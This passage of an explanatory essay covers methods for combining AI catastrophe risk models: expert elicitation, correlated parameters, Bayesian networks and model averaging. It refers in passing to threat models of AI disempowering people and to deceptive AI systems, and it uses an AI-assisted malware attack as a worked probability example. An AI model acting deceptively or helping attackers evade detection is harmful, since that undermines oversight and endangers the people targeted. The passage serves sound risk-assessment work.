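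Most disputes mix the two cases. Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about whether people can give an AI good values, so someone who is unsure between them should average the risks that their answers imply. But Carlsmith and the people who worry about gradual disempowerment describe different routes to catastrophe, and both can be right. A modeller could therefore average the rival estimates for each route and then combine the routes, as long as she keeps any correlation between an expert's opinions about the two routes.

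### What risk modellers do in late 2026

There is no standard method for combining these models. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) list combining results from several models among the areas that still need research. Their paper, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, governance and risk modelling. The paper also finds no consensus on what counts as the state of the art, even though the European Union's code of practice tells AI developers to use state-of-the-art methods.

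The usual procedure is clearer within a single model. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a confidence interval for each factor, let them discuss their answers, and fit distributions to the results. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws values from these distributions thousands of times and calculates the harm for each draw.

This procedure has the same danger that came up with Carlsmith's reviewers. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, most current models assume that their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about published attempts to quantify AI risk in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping the malware avoid detection. Suppose a good system gives an attacker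 a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, a poor one gives 10%, and the modeller considers both systems equally likely. Each step then has an average chance of 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But the attack succeeds 81% of the time with the good system and 1% with the poor one, which averages 41%.

Modelling these dependencies takes a lot of work, since five parameters have ten pairs that might be correlated and ten parameters have forty-five. The workshop paper argues for small models for this reason. A Bayesian network can often reduce the work by adding one variable, such as the system's overall skill, with arrows to all the steps it affects.

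Many of the workshop's participants expected the field to need several models instead of one, partly because the models would inform different decisions. A regulator who wants to know whether a system has crossed a threshold needs a cautious upper estimate, while a company choosing between safeguards needs an accurate account of how each one works. Jackson and colleagues had left open whether to build one large network or several small ones, but expected small and medium-sized networks in the near term.

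The other reason is uncertainty about structure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests running several models with different assumptions and comparing or averaging their results, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. It mentions Bayesian model averaging, which weather forecasters can use well because they learn every day which model did best. As the same paper points out, the AI catastrophes being modelled haven't happened, so risk modellers can't weight their models by how well they predicted them. They could instead test parts of a model, for example by measuring in a controlled trial how much an AI system helps novice hackers. Such a trial would help to choose between two models of cyberattacks, but it would give little reason to prefer Carlsmith's story to the gradual one.

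Averaging also conflicts with another of the workshop's conclusions, that many current methods may give only lower bounds on the total risk because each model covers only selected scenarios. If three models cover three different kinds of attack, the average of their estimates is lower than the largest estimate, which may already be too low. A modeller should add up the expected damage from separate scenarios, and average only models of the same scenario.

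The workshop paper says that confidence should increase when models built on different assumptions reach similar estimates. As with experts who share a source, this is right only if the models draw on different evidence. Murray and colleagues, among others, have tried using language models to supply the estimates, which makes shared evidence a bigger problem. Simulated experts are cheap, and some studies have found that their estimates correlate well with people's. But a hundred simulated experts from one language model all rely on the same training data, and they may be systematically wrong about systems like themselves.

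Software can also help at an earlier stage. A project called AMTAIR automatically extracts networks from written arguments, which would make it easier to collect many people's models in the same format. But someone would still have to ask the writers what they meant by each variable and each missing arrow.

Cybersecurity modellers already share a catalogue of attackers' methods, MITRE ATT&CK, so two teams that use it can at least tell whether they are describing the same step of an attack. According to the workshop paper, no equivalent exists for loss of control, manipulation or biological weapons. Gradual disempowerment is harder still. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as disruption of the labour market. Gradual disempowerment also involves a loop in which people lose influence, institutions respond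 to them less, and they lose more influence as a result. A Bayesian network would therefore need separate variables for each period.

The workshop paper proposes a less demanding kind of agreement, in which two models may differ widely about the expected damage but still rank three safeguards in the same order. That can be enough for a decision. This should work well for models of the same kind of attack, but it is less likely to work for models of different routes to catastrophe. Better methods for detecting deceptive AI systems might rank first under Carlsmith's chain and near the bottom under gradual disempowerment, where the systems may be doing exactly what their owners ask.
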